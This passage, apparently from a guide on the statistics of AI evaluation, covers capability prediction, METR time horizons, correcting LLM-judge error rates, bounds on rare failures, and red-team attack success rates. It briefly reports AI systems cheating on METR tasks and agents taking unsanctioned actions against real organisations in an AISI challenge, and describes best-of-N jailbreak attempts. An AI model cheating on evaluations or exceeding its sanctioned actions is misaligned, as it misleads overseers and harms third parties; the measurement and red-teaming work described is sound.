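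GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items per rubric, with three people per item, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

A system's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a system has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and an item demands 4, it will probably fail because the item demands more than its ability. To make the actual predictions, the researchers trained a separate random forest on the 19 features for each of 15 systems. They compared these with two models that used the text of the question instead. One was a random forest trained on *embeddings*, which represent the meanings of words as numbers, and the other was a small Llama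 model fine-tuned to predict success.

| Test items | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

*Results from Zhou and colleagues: AUC, with calibration error in brackets (the average gap between predicted and actual success rates). Averages over 15 systems give more weight to the more accurate ones.*

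On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranked items as well as the demand levels did. However, it took 300 hours to train per system on a graphics processor, while the demand-level method took four seconds on an ordinary processor. On new benchmarks, the demand levels did clearly better, and the embeddings did worse than chance. Testing only on familiar tasks would not have shown this difference.

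The predictions were also less accurate on new benchmarks, where evaluators need them most. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 systems, the AUC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the range of demands that the training items cover, and to a shortage of items hard enough for the best systems. That is plausible, but it remains to be shown that more items would fix the problem. The AUCs may also overstate how well the method works, because the items come from benchmarks of very different difficulty. A predictor can get a high AUC by distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones, even if it ranks the items within each benchmark poorly.

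*Nature* published the study in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks for systems such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are AUCs of 0.882 and 0.870, but those are for familiar tasks. The AUCs for new tasks were 0.852 and 0.843. If the 88% is an AUC, it means that the predictor ranks a success above a failure 88% of the time, not that it is right about 88% of items. Accuracy would be a weak test in any case, because always predicting success would be right for 84.3% of o1's items.

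### Assessors and measurement layouts in Melting Pot

A random forest predicts how likely a system is to succeed but doesn't describe the system's strengths. A *measurement layout* is a Bayesian model that estimates a system's abilities from its past scores, then predicts new scores by comparing those abilities with what each task requires. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on the Melting Pot contest, in which AI agents interact in simulated worlds that test cooperation. The agents were not language models, but the statistical problem is the same.

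The contest organisers had labelled each of 51 test scenarios with the kinds of cooperation it demands, such as reciprocity or teaching. The measurement layout uses seven of these demands and multiplies together one number for each to get an expected score between 0 and 1. If a scenario has the demand, the number is the agent's ability to meet it. Otherwise, it is a "base chance" that is the same for all demands. One entry had a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity ability of 0.416. Its expected score is 0.837⁷ = 0.29 in a scenario with none of the demands and 0.837⁶ × 0.416 = 0.14 in one that demands only reciprocity. Under this formula, the probability of success without any demands is the base chance to the seventh power, although the paper describes the base chance itself as that probability.

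XGBoost and TabPFN, two flexible machine learning methods, predicted slightly better than the measurement layouts, which did about as well as a linear regression. For most entries, all of these methods predicted better than the mean score did, but for several entries none predicted well. Though slightly less accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN, the layouts also provide ability profiles. These suggest that the leading entries owed much of their success to scenarios that didn't require cooperation, which can't be seen from the contest scores alone.

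However, the researchers chose the seven demands after looking at the results. They started with 16, removed duplicates, and kept only those associated with lower scores. This last step makes some sense because a demand should make a task harder, but it guarantees that the remaining features look like real demands. The selection also appears to have used all the scores, including those later set aside for testing, which would make the test too easy.

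The test also provides little evidence of how well the models predict scores on new scenarios. Most entries had 816 scores, 16 for each scenario, and the researchers used 653 for training. Since 653 isn't a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have had scores in both the training and test sets, and a random split would put scores from nearly every scenario in both. The models were therefore mostly predicting further rounds of scenarios that were already in their training data. Leaving out whole scenarios would have been a better test.

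### Predicting a benchmark score from its description

Someone planning a benchmark may want to predict scores before any items exist. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers, each with a description of the task and test conditions. They removed data set names and results from the descriptions, then asked several language models to predict each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

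GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 on those from 2025. Predicting the average score every time gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0. The 2025 results were published after GPT-5's training data ended, so its similar error on them suggests that its accuracy didn't come only from published scores in that data. In a pilot, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions with an average error of 19.6 points, barely better than the 21.7 from predicting the average. GPT-5 was also more accurate than the students on the same descriptions.

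An error of 15 points is still very large. If a system's true accuracy is 50%, testing it on eight randomly chosen items gives an average error of about 14 points, so a developer who can write eight items will learn at least as much by running them as by relying on the prediction.

GPT-5 was more useful for ranking. It predicted which of two parts of the same benchmark would have the higher score under matched conditions much more often than chance, especially when the gap was large. That could help a developer decide which of several test ideas to build first. The study covered only predictions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o scores, so it can't show whether the method works for newer systems.

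### METR's time horizon

A prediction model can also supply the headline result. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, distinguish averages and extremes from "functional" summaries, which describe how performance changes with a feature such as difficulty. The best-known example comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, mostly on software tasks. Its only feature is the time that skilled people need for each task. METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

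chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. This is the basic model from item response theory, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/β)

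An invented system with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes and a 35% chance of success on a four-hour task. It will fail many half-hour tasks despite its two-hour horizon. The horizon measures how long the work takes a person, not how long the system runs.

The horizon becomes very uncertain when a system solves most of the available tasks. Suppose a system solves 60% of the longest tasks, which take people eight hours. The curve then reaches 50% at 12.8 hours if β is 0.6 and at 20.4 hours if β is 0.3. Without tasks longer than eight hours, we can't tell which value is right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart.

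Choices made after testing also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) came with a correction that cut recent systems' time horizons by up to 20%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 post gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the system cheated. Quoting any one of these figures without its scoring rule would be misleading. METR doesn't consider them robust, and it had warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

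The logistic formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 systems by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid rise between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and o1, at about 40, may come from this flat stretch. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better under several *proper scoring rules*, which are measures, such as the Brier score, that give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports its true probabilities. These results are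 a strong reason to publish the fitted curve and its errors along with the horizon.

A curve that fits the tested tasks well can still mispredict success on other kinds of work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because software can score them automatically and few penalise mistakes or require working with others. METR acknowledges these differences. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) respond in part with longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

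In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He points to data from inside OpenAI, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. These data are closer to real work, but staff choose which tasks to give to AI, and they may choose harder ones as systems improve. The comparison is good evidence against applying METR's horizons directly to research work, but weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving.

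### Using predictions in a report

A validated prediction model can support a claim about accuracy on a workload whose items are similar to the test items but occur in a different mix. The expected accuracy is the average predicted probability of success across the workload's items. Its uncertainty should be estimated from tests on whole benchmarks or tasks left out of training, because thousands of items from one benchmark show only how well the prediction model works on that benchmark.

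Predictions can also help decide when a person should take over. Suppose a company sent every request with a predicted success rate below 60% to its staff. Based on B's scores by language, staff would get the Swahili and Yoruba items. B would keep 170 of the 200 items and get 149 of them right, which is 88%, compared with 81% on all 200. The 88% is slightly optimistic because the same data is used to predict B's success and to measure it.

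Predicting how well a new system will do requires results from that system. Suppose an analyst used A's score in each language to predict B's success. The predictions would rank the items as well as B's own scores would, because both systems do best in English, then Spanish, Swahili and Yoruba. But the average prediction would be 75%, six points below B's actual score, and the prediction for Swahili would be 65%, when B got only half of those items right. Even a few dozen trials of the new system would help correct the average prediction, though not the prediction for each language.

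Evaluators who publish predicted scores should label them as predictions, including any that fill gaps in a results table, so that readers don't mistake them for test results. They should also list all the features they considered, say which they kept, and report the Brier score and AUC alongside those of the simplest baseline. Rare failures need separate treatment because a handful of examples gives a predictive model little to learn from.

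## Correcting scores given by a judge model

Many published test results are based on a judge model's predictions of what a careful human would decide, such as whether an answer is harmful, and some of those predictions are wrong. Evaluators use judge models because they can grade thousands of answers for a few dollars. A small sample of human labels is enough to correct a judge's average error, but the corrected figure is sometimes hardly more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

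### More answers don't remove the error

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. They equal 100% minus the false negative rate and 100% minus the false positive rate. If a share θ of a system's answers is harmful, then on average

judge's rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

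Suppose 8% of a system's answers are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 94.5%. Among 10,000 answers, it will miss about 88 of the 800 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 506 of the 9,200 harmless ones. It will therefore flag about 12% of all answers as harmful, about 1.5 times the true rate.

With 10,000 answers, the ordinary 95% interval around 12% runs from 11.4% to 12.6%. With 100,000 answers it runs from 11.8% to 12.2%, which is narrower but still centred on the wrong rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% grading 1,000 answers. The ordinary 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

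Whether a judge overstates or understates the rate of harmful answers depends on the true rate. The judge in the example overstates it when fewer than about a third of the answers are harmful, and understates it when more are.

### Two corrections from 300 human labels

In another invented example, a judge flags 12% of a system's 10,000 answers as harmful. Humans then label a random 300 of them.

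| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans call it harmful | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| Humans call it harmless | 15 | 258 | 273 |
| Total | 39 | 261 | 300 |

*Invented data: 300 answers with labels from both humans and the judge.*

The judge's sensitivity is 24/27, or 88.9%, and its specificity is 258/273, or 94.5%. Solving the equation above for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

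corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.12 + 0.945 − 1) / (0.889 + 0.945 − 1), or 7.8%.

*Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. It estimates the judge's average error from the labelled answers and removes it from the judge's overall rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label)

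If a harmful label counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the average difference is (27 − 39)/300, or −4 points, so the corrected rate is 12% − 4% = 8%. The correction works because the judge's average error on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all the answers.

The standard error has one part for each sample:

SE = √(variance of the judge's labels / 10,000 + variance of the differences / 300)

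The judge's labels have a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The difference between the human and judge labels is +1 for the 3 misses, −1 for the 15 false alarms and 0 for everything else, so its variance is 18/300 − 0.04² = 0.0584. The standard error of the corrected rate is therefore √(0.1056/10,000 + 0.0584/300), or 1.43 points. The 300 human labels alone give a rate of 9.0% with a standard error of 1.65 points. Reducing that to 1.43 points without the judge would take about 400 human labels, so adding the judge's 10,000 labels reduces the standard error about as much as adding 100 human labels would.

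Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 differences. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which adapts the method to search results, points out that every extra judged example lowers the variance without adding bias. In this example, though, even an unlimited number of judged answers would only lower the standard error from 1.43 to 1.40 points, while doubling the human labels would lower it to 1.04.

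The Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of 1.67 points by Lee and colleagues' formula, so it is no more precise than the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples Rogan–Gladen is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect.

### How much weight to give the judge

Basic prediction-powered inference gives the judge more weight than it deserves. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the evaluator choose how far to adjust them:

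corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the basic method. In the example, the judge flagged 13% of the sample but only 12% of all the answers, so the sample probably contains slightly too many harmful answers, and the human rate of 9% should come down a little. The best λ depends on how much more often humans find harm in flagged answers than in others. Here they found it in 61.5% of the flagged answers and 1.1% of the others, a difference of 0.604. Multiplying this by 10,000/10,300, to allow for the limited number of judged answers, gives λ = 0.59.

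| Method | Harmful rate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 12.0 | 0.32 | (biased) |
| Human labels alone | 9.0 | 1.65 | 300 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.8 | 1.67 | 290 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.0 | 1.43 | 400 |
| Tuned version | 8.4 | 1.18 | 590 |

*Invented data: estimates in percent and standard errors in percentage points.*

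Tuning nearly doubles the effective sample size. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels no other standard method is more precise in large samples. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same 300 labels, only 27 of which are "harmful", so the real gain could be somewhat smaller. Tuning is still the best default, because with a weak judge an untuned correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. That would have happened here, by a small margin, if the judge had raised 22 false alarms in the sample instead of 15.

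### When the judge adds almost nothing

Lee and colleagues worked out how good a judge must be for the Rogan–Gladen correction to do better than using the same number of human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are harmful. If 8% of the answers are harmful, both must be at least about 94%.

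They then checked seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the threshold. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test of preferences. The tuned method has no threshold because λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, but with a poor judge the result depends almost entirely on the human labels.

Chen and colleagues, for example, tested their method on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and the judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. In each of 1,000 random splits, they treated 10% of the votes as known and estimated the overall win rate. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The tuned intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared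 with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen.

The paper presents this as a success for tuning, and it is an improvement on Rogan–Gladen. But these judges seem to have added nothing, because the ordinary formula would give an interval only about 24 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 known votes alone. An evaluator should always report the estimate from the human labels alone next to the corrected one, to show whether the judge was worth using.

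### A fresh check for each system

Because human labels are expensive, evaluators may reuse a judge's sensitivity and specificity from one system on the next, but this is safe only if the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose that systems A and B both give harmful answers 8% of the time, but B writes in a style that raises the judge's false alarm rate by five points. B's raw rate will be 4.6 points higher than A's. Correcting both rates with A's sensitivity and specificity divides that gap by 0.834 (their sum minus 1), which widens it to 5.5 points even though the true rates are equal.

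The divisor is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. With a J of 0.3, the same 4.6-point gap would become about 15 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind on real data. He had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to MMLU-Pro questions. He used the benchmark's answer key to determine which answers were correct.

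| Subject and judge | True lead of Gemma 3 | Raw judge scores | Rogan–Gladen, shared figures | Tuned method, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

*Results from Fiedler, in percentage points.*

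In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges scored it well below the other model. The shared correction made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. The 95% intervals for the raw and shared estimates all excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident that the wrong model was better. Gemma 4 underrated Gemma 3 even though they belong to the same family, so evaluators can't assume that a judge favours models from its own family.

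The tuned method, with separate human labels for each model, correctly identified the better model in biology but exaggerated its lead, and most of the method's intervals missed the true value. Fiedler attributes this to the poor judges. An unlucky choice of labelled questions may also have contributed, since the results appear to come from a single split.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, with confidence intervals. In biology this would have clearly shown the problem, since J for Mistral Large was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In mathematics the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Finding no clear difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction across systems, and an evaluator with enough labels for this check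 might as well use them to correct each system separately. Changing the judge takes less work, because the new judge can grade the answers that humans have already labelled.

### Corrections for subgroups

A judge's error rates may also differ between subgroups, so an overall correction can be right on average but wrong for each language. If the 300 labelled answers had the same mix of languages as the 200 invented items, only 15 would be in Yoruba. At a harmful rate of 8%, about one of those would be harmful, which is too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity in Yoruba.

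Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, combine the tuned correction with partial pooling. Their method has three steps:

1. calculate the tuned estimate for each subgroup from its own labels;
2. fit a regression that predicts a subgroup's score from the judge's average score there;
3. average the two, giving the subgroup's own estimate a weight of σ² / (σ² + SE²), where σ measures how far true scores typically lie from the regression's predictions.

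Subgroups with few labels therefore depend mostly on the regression. In an extended version, related subgroups also inform one another.

The researchers tested it on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 language model responses from 1 to 100. They divided the responses into 63 subgroups, one for each combination of 21 models and three types of conversation. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted every rating for about six dollars in total. The researchers then pretended to know only a random 10% of the human ratings, about 108 per subgroup, and compared their estimates with the true averages. They repeated this 100 times.

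| Method | Using the judge | Using the judge and response features |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Tuned correction | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| With smoothing | 2.25 | 1.53 |
| With smoothing between related subgroups | 1.94 | 1.72 |

*Results from Kawano and colleagues: typical error (root mean squared error) of the subgroup averages, in rating points. The first row uses neither the judge nor the features.*

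The tuned correction with the judge alone reduced the typical error by only 3%, as much as adding about 7% more human ratings would. The judge's scores predicted individual human ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.40, but its subgroup averages had a correlation of 0.93 with the human averages. Smoothing helped much more because it uses those subgroup averages. The 95% intervals contained the true averages between 94% and 96% of the time.

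The best result, 1.53, is 39% below the error from human ratings alone, but part of that reduction comes from a response feature that records whether the user chose that response over the alternatives. People gave the responses they chose an average of 82 points and the others 54, so this feature is itself a human judgement, which most evaluators won't have for every answer. The best result with the judge alone, 1.94, is a 22% reduction and a more realistic guide.

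The researchers also tested the methods on benchmark questions, using earlier models' results instead of a judge's scores. When a single weak model supplied the predictions, the untuned correction raised the typical error from 8.2 points to about 10.5, while the tuned one left it almost unchanged.

Nobody knows in advance which version will work best, so Kawano and colleagues propose choosing one using only the labelled sample. They use five-fold cross-validation, comparing each version's estimates with the human averages in the part left out. Those averages are noisy, which makes every version look worse than it is, so the researchers subtract an estimate of the noise. Over the 100 repetitions, the resulting error score averaged 1.07 times the true error, compared with four times for ordinary cross-validation. Both approaches chose about equally good versions, so the benefit of the correction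 is a better measure of how accurate the chosen version's estimates are. The score can still be far off for a single sample. In the paper's worked example, it was 1.09 for a version whose typical error is 1.53.

### Which answers humans label, and how well

All of these calculations assume that humans label a random sample of the answers. Suppose the evaluator in the first example had instead assembled 150 harmful and 150 harmless answers. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would flag about 142 of the 300, and prediction-powered inference would add 2.8 points to the judge's 12% instead of subtracting four points. Rogan–Gladen would still give 7.8%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many harmful answers the sample contains. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

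The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when humans mostly review answers that the judge has flagged. Harmful answers that the judge missed then rarely enter the sample, so the judge's sensitivity is overestimated. If an evaluator deliberately samples flagged answers more often, weighting each human label by the inverse of its selection probability removes the resulting bias from prediction-powered inference.

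When people label the answers they complain about or find interesting, the probability of each answer entering the sample is unknown. Kawano and colleagues simulated this on PRISM by making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample. As the number of labels grew, the bias persisted, and the intervals narrowed and missed the true value more often. The judge's scores couldn't correct the bias because they differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, compared with 28 for the users' own ratings.

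Both corrections also treat the human labels as the truth. If the labellers wrongly flag 2% of harmless answers, a true harmful rate of 8% will appear as nearly 10%, and having the model judge more answers will not reveal the error. As with labels for subgroups, at least two people should label each answer independently, and the evaluator should decide in advance how to settle disagreements. On questions where careful people often disagree, there may be no single true rate to estimate.

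In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to disclose the judge's prompt and version and how extensively humans checked its scores. It gives the example of a judge that systematically misclassifies refusals. The most useful addition would be the four counts of agreement and disagreement between the judge and humans for each system. With those and the judge's overall rate, a reader can calculate every correction in this section.

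## Reporting rare failures and small safety tests

A few hundred human labels are enough to measure the 8% harmful rate in the last section's examples, but many safety claims are about failures so rare that a test of that size may not find any. If a system does nothing dangerous in 300 trials, its observed failure rate is 0% and the normal interval has zero width. But a system that fails once in 10,000 requests also has a 97% chance of showing no failures in 300 trials, and it would fail about 100 times a day if it handled a million daily requests. A safety result therefore needs an upper bound, the highest failure rate that the results don't rule out.

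### What a clean record rules out

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. It is one-sided because the claim is only that the failure rate isn't too high. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer.

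| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the first three of these and warns that "a bound is not a measurement". A system whose failure rate has an upper bound of 1% may fail nearly that often, or never.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A run with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, 59% of runs would have no failures, so such a run is very weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

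An evaluator can rule out a 1% failure rate after seeing some failures, but needs 473 trials with one failure, 628 with two and 773 with three. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies for simulated robots, suggests starting small and adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves money but can weaken the guarantee. Suppose an evaluator runs 299 trials and, after seeing one failure, adds 174 more and applies the ordinary bound to all 473. A system with a true failure rate of 1% can then pass with no failures in the first 299 trials or with one in all 473, which raises its probability of passing from 5.0% to 7.6%. To avoid this, the evaluator should fix the stages in advance and use a stricter bound at each.

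### Trials that don't resemble use

The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test. If the test leaves out the kind of request that causes failures, the failure rate in real use could be almost anything. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares the wording of two sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 real user queries. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is a good reason not to apply the bound to ordinary traffic, but we can't tell from it whether the tests resemble real attacks, because the real queries came from ordinary use.

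The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If 300 requests consist of ten variants of each of 30 templates, and scores within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The trials then provide as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because the scores don't vary. The estimate has to come from earlier tests in which some trials failed.

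Developers sometimes claim a very low failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a system wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests and a separate classifier misses 1%, multiplication gives 1 in 10,000, but the combined rate is still 1% if the same requests get past both. *R-BED* therefore uses the smaller of the two rates as the upper bound unless there is evidence of independence.

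A similar problem arises when evaluators test a long task in parts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a test of a dangerous four-step task, in which the agent starts each step from a prepared position and fails all ten trials of every step. They calculate how many attempts at single steps the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. From the same 40 failures, they get at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any step in real use than in the test, which evaluators can't check from the test results.

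### What an attack success rate counts

In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. Evaluators often summarise the results as an *attack success rate*. Despite its name, this is usually the share of goals that attackers achieve, not the share of attacks that succeed, and a goal may get one attempt or hundreds (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*).

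Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which two methods of attacking a Llama 2 model had success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method picked the most promising of 392 responses per goal, while the second had only one response. With 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, so we can't tell from these rates which method is better. In another study, 17 attack methods got about 50 attempts per request, while the baseline of unaltered requests got one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 attempts on one model, 83% succeeded at least once. Most of the attack methods had scored below 60% on that model, though with a different judge.

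For an attacker with N attempts, the success rate is pass@k with k = N, which is the average over requests of

1 − (1 − θ)^N

where θ is the chance of success per attempt on a given request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets θ differ between requests, and these differences determine how fast the rate grows.

| How a 1% success rate arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
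|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance, the rest have none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*Invented data: share of requests with at least one success.*

An evaluator who has tried each request only once can't tell these cases apart. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They collected one response to each request at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1. In the single-response test, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both answered 1.6% of requests harmfully. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%, so the single-response test had missed most of the risk posed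 by a user who keeps trying.

Such counts need an extremely accurate judge, though. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 on average has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless responses. Evaluators should have people check the flagged responses before reporting that a request "eventually succeeds".

The attack success rate depends as much on the choice of requests as on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found some that asked for tips on dating apps. Ten requests were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but complying would clearly have broken them in only one case. A system that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong, so rates from different sets of requests aren't comparable.

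The numerator and denominator also need the same unit. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Anthropic reported 4 flagged prompts out of 328 for Claude 2, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, although users receive individual responses. In live red teaming, an expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100.

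In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. There were 19 such actions, so the result can be reported as 8% of runs or as 16 actions per 100 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. A failure rate for that model should use only its own runs as the denominator.

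### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even developers who can run 30,000 trials cannot test a billion requests before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They start from the fact that each request has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. If that probability is one in a hundred for one request and one in a million for another, trying each once may not produce the behaviour in either case.

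Their method has four steps:

1. estimate this probability, p, for each request in a test set of 100 to 1,000;
2. take the ten highest and convert each to a score, −log(−log p);
3. fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such requests are;
4. extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use.

*Extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, gives three possible shapes for the far end of a distribution. The straight line follows from one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

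Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. On this line, every tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The forecast is therefore 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A developer who expects to receive 100,000 such requests can expect the riskiest to succeed about once in 60 attempts.

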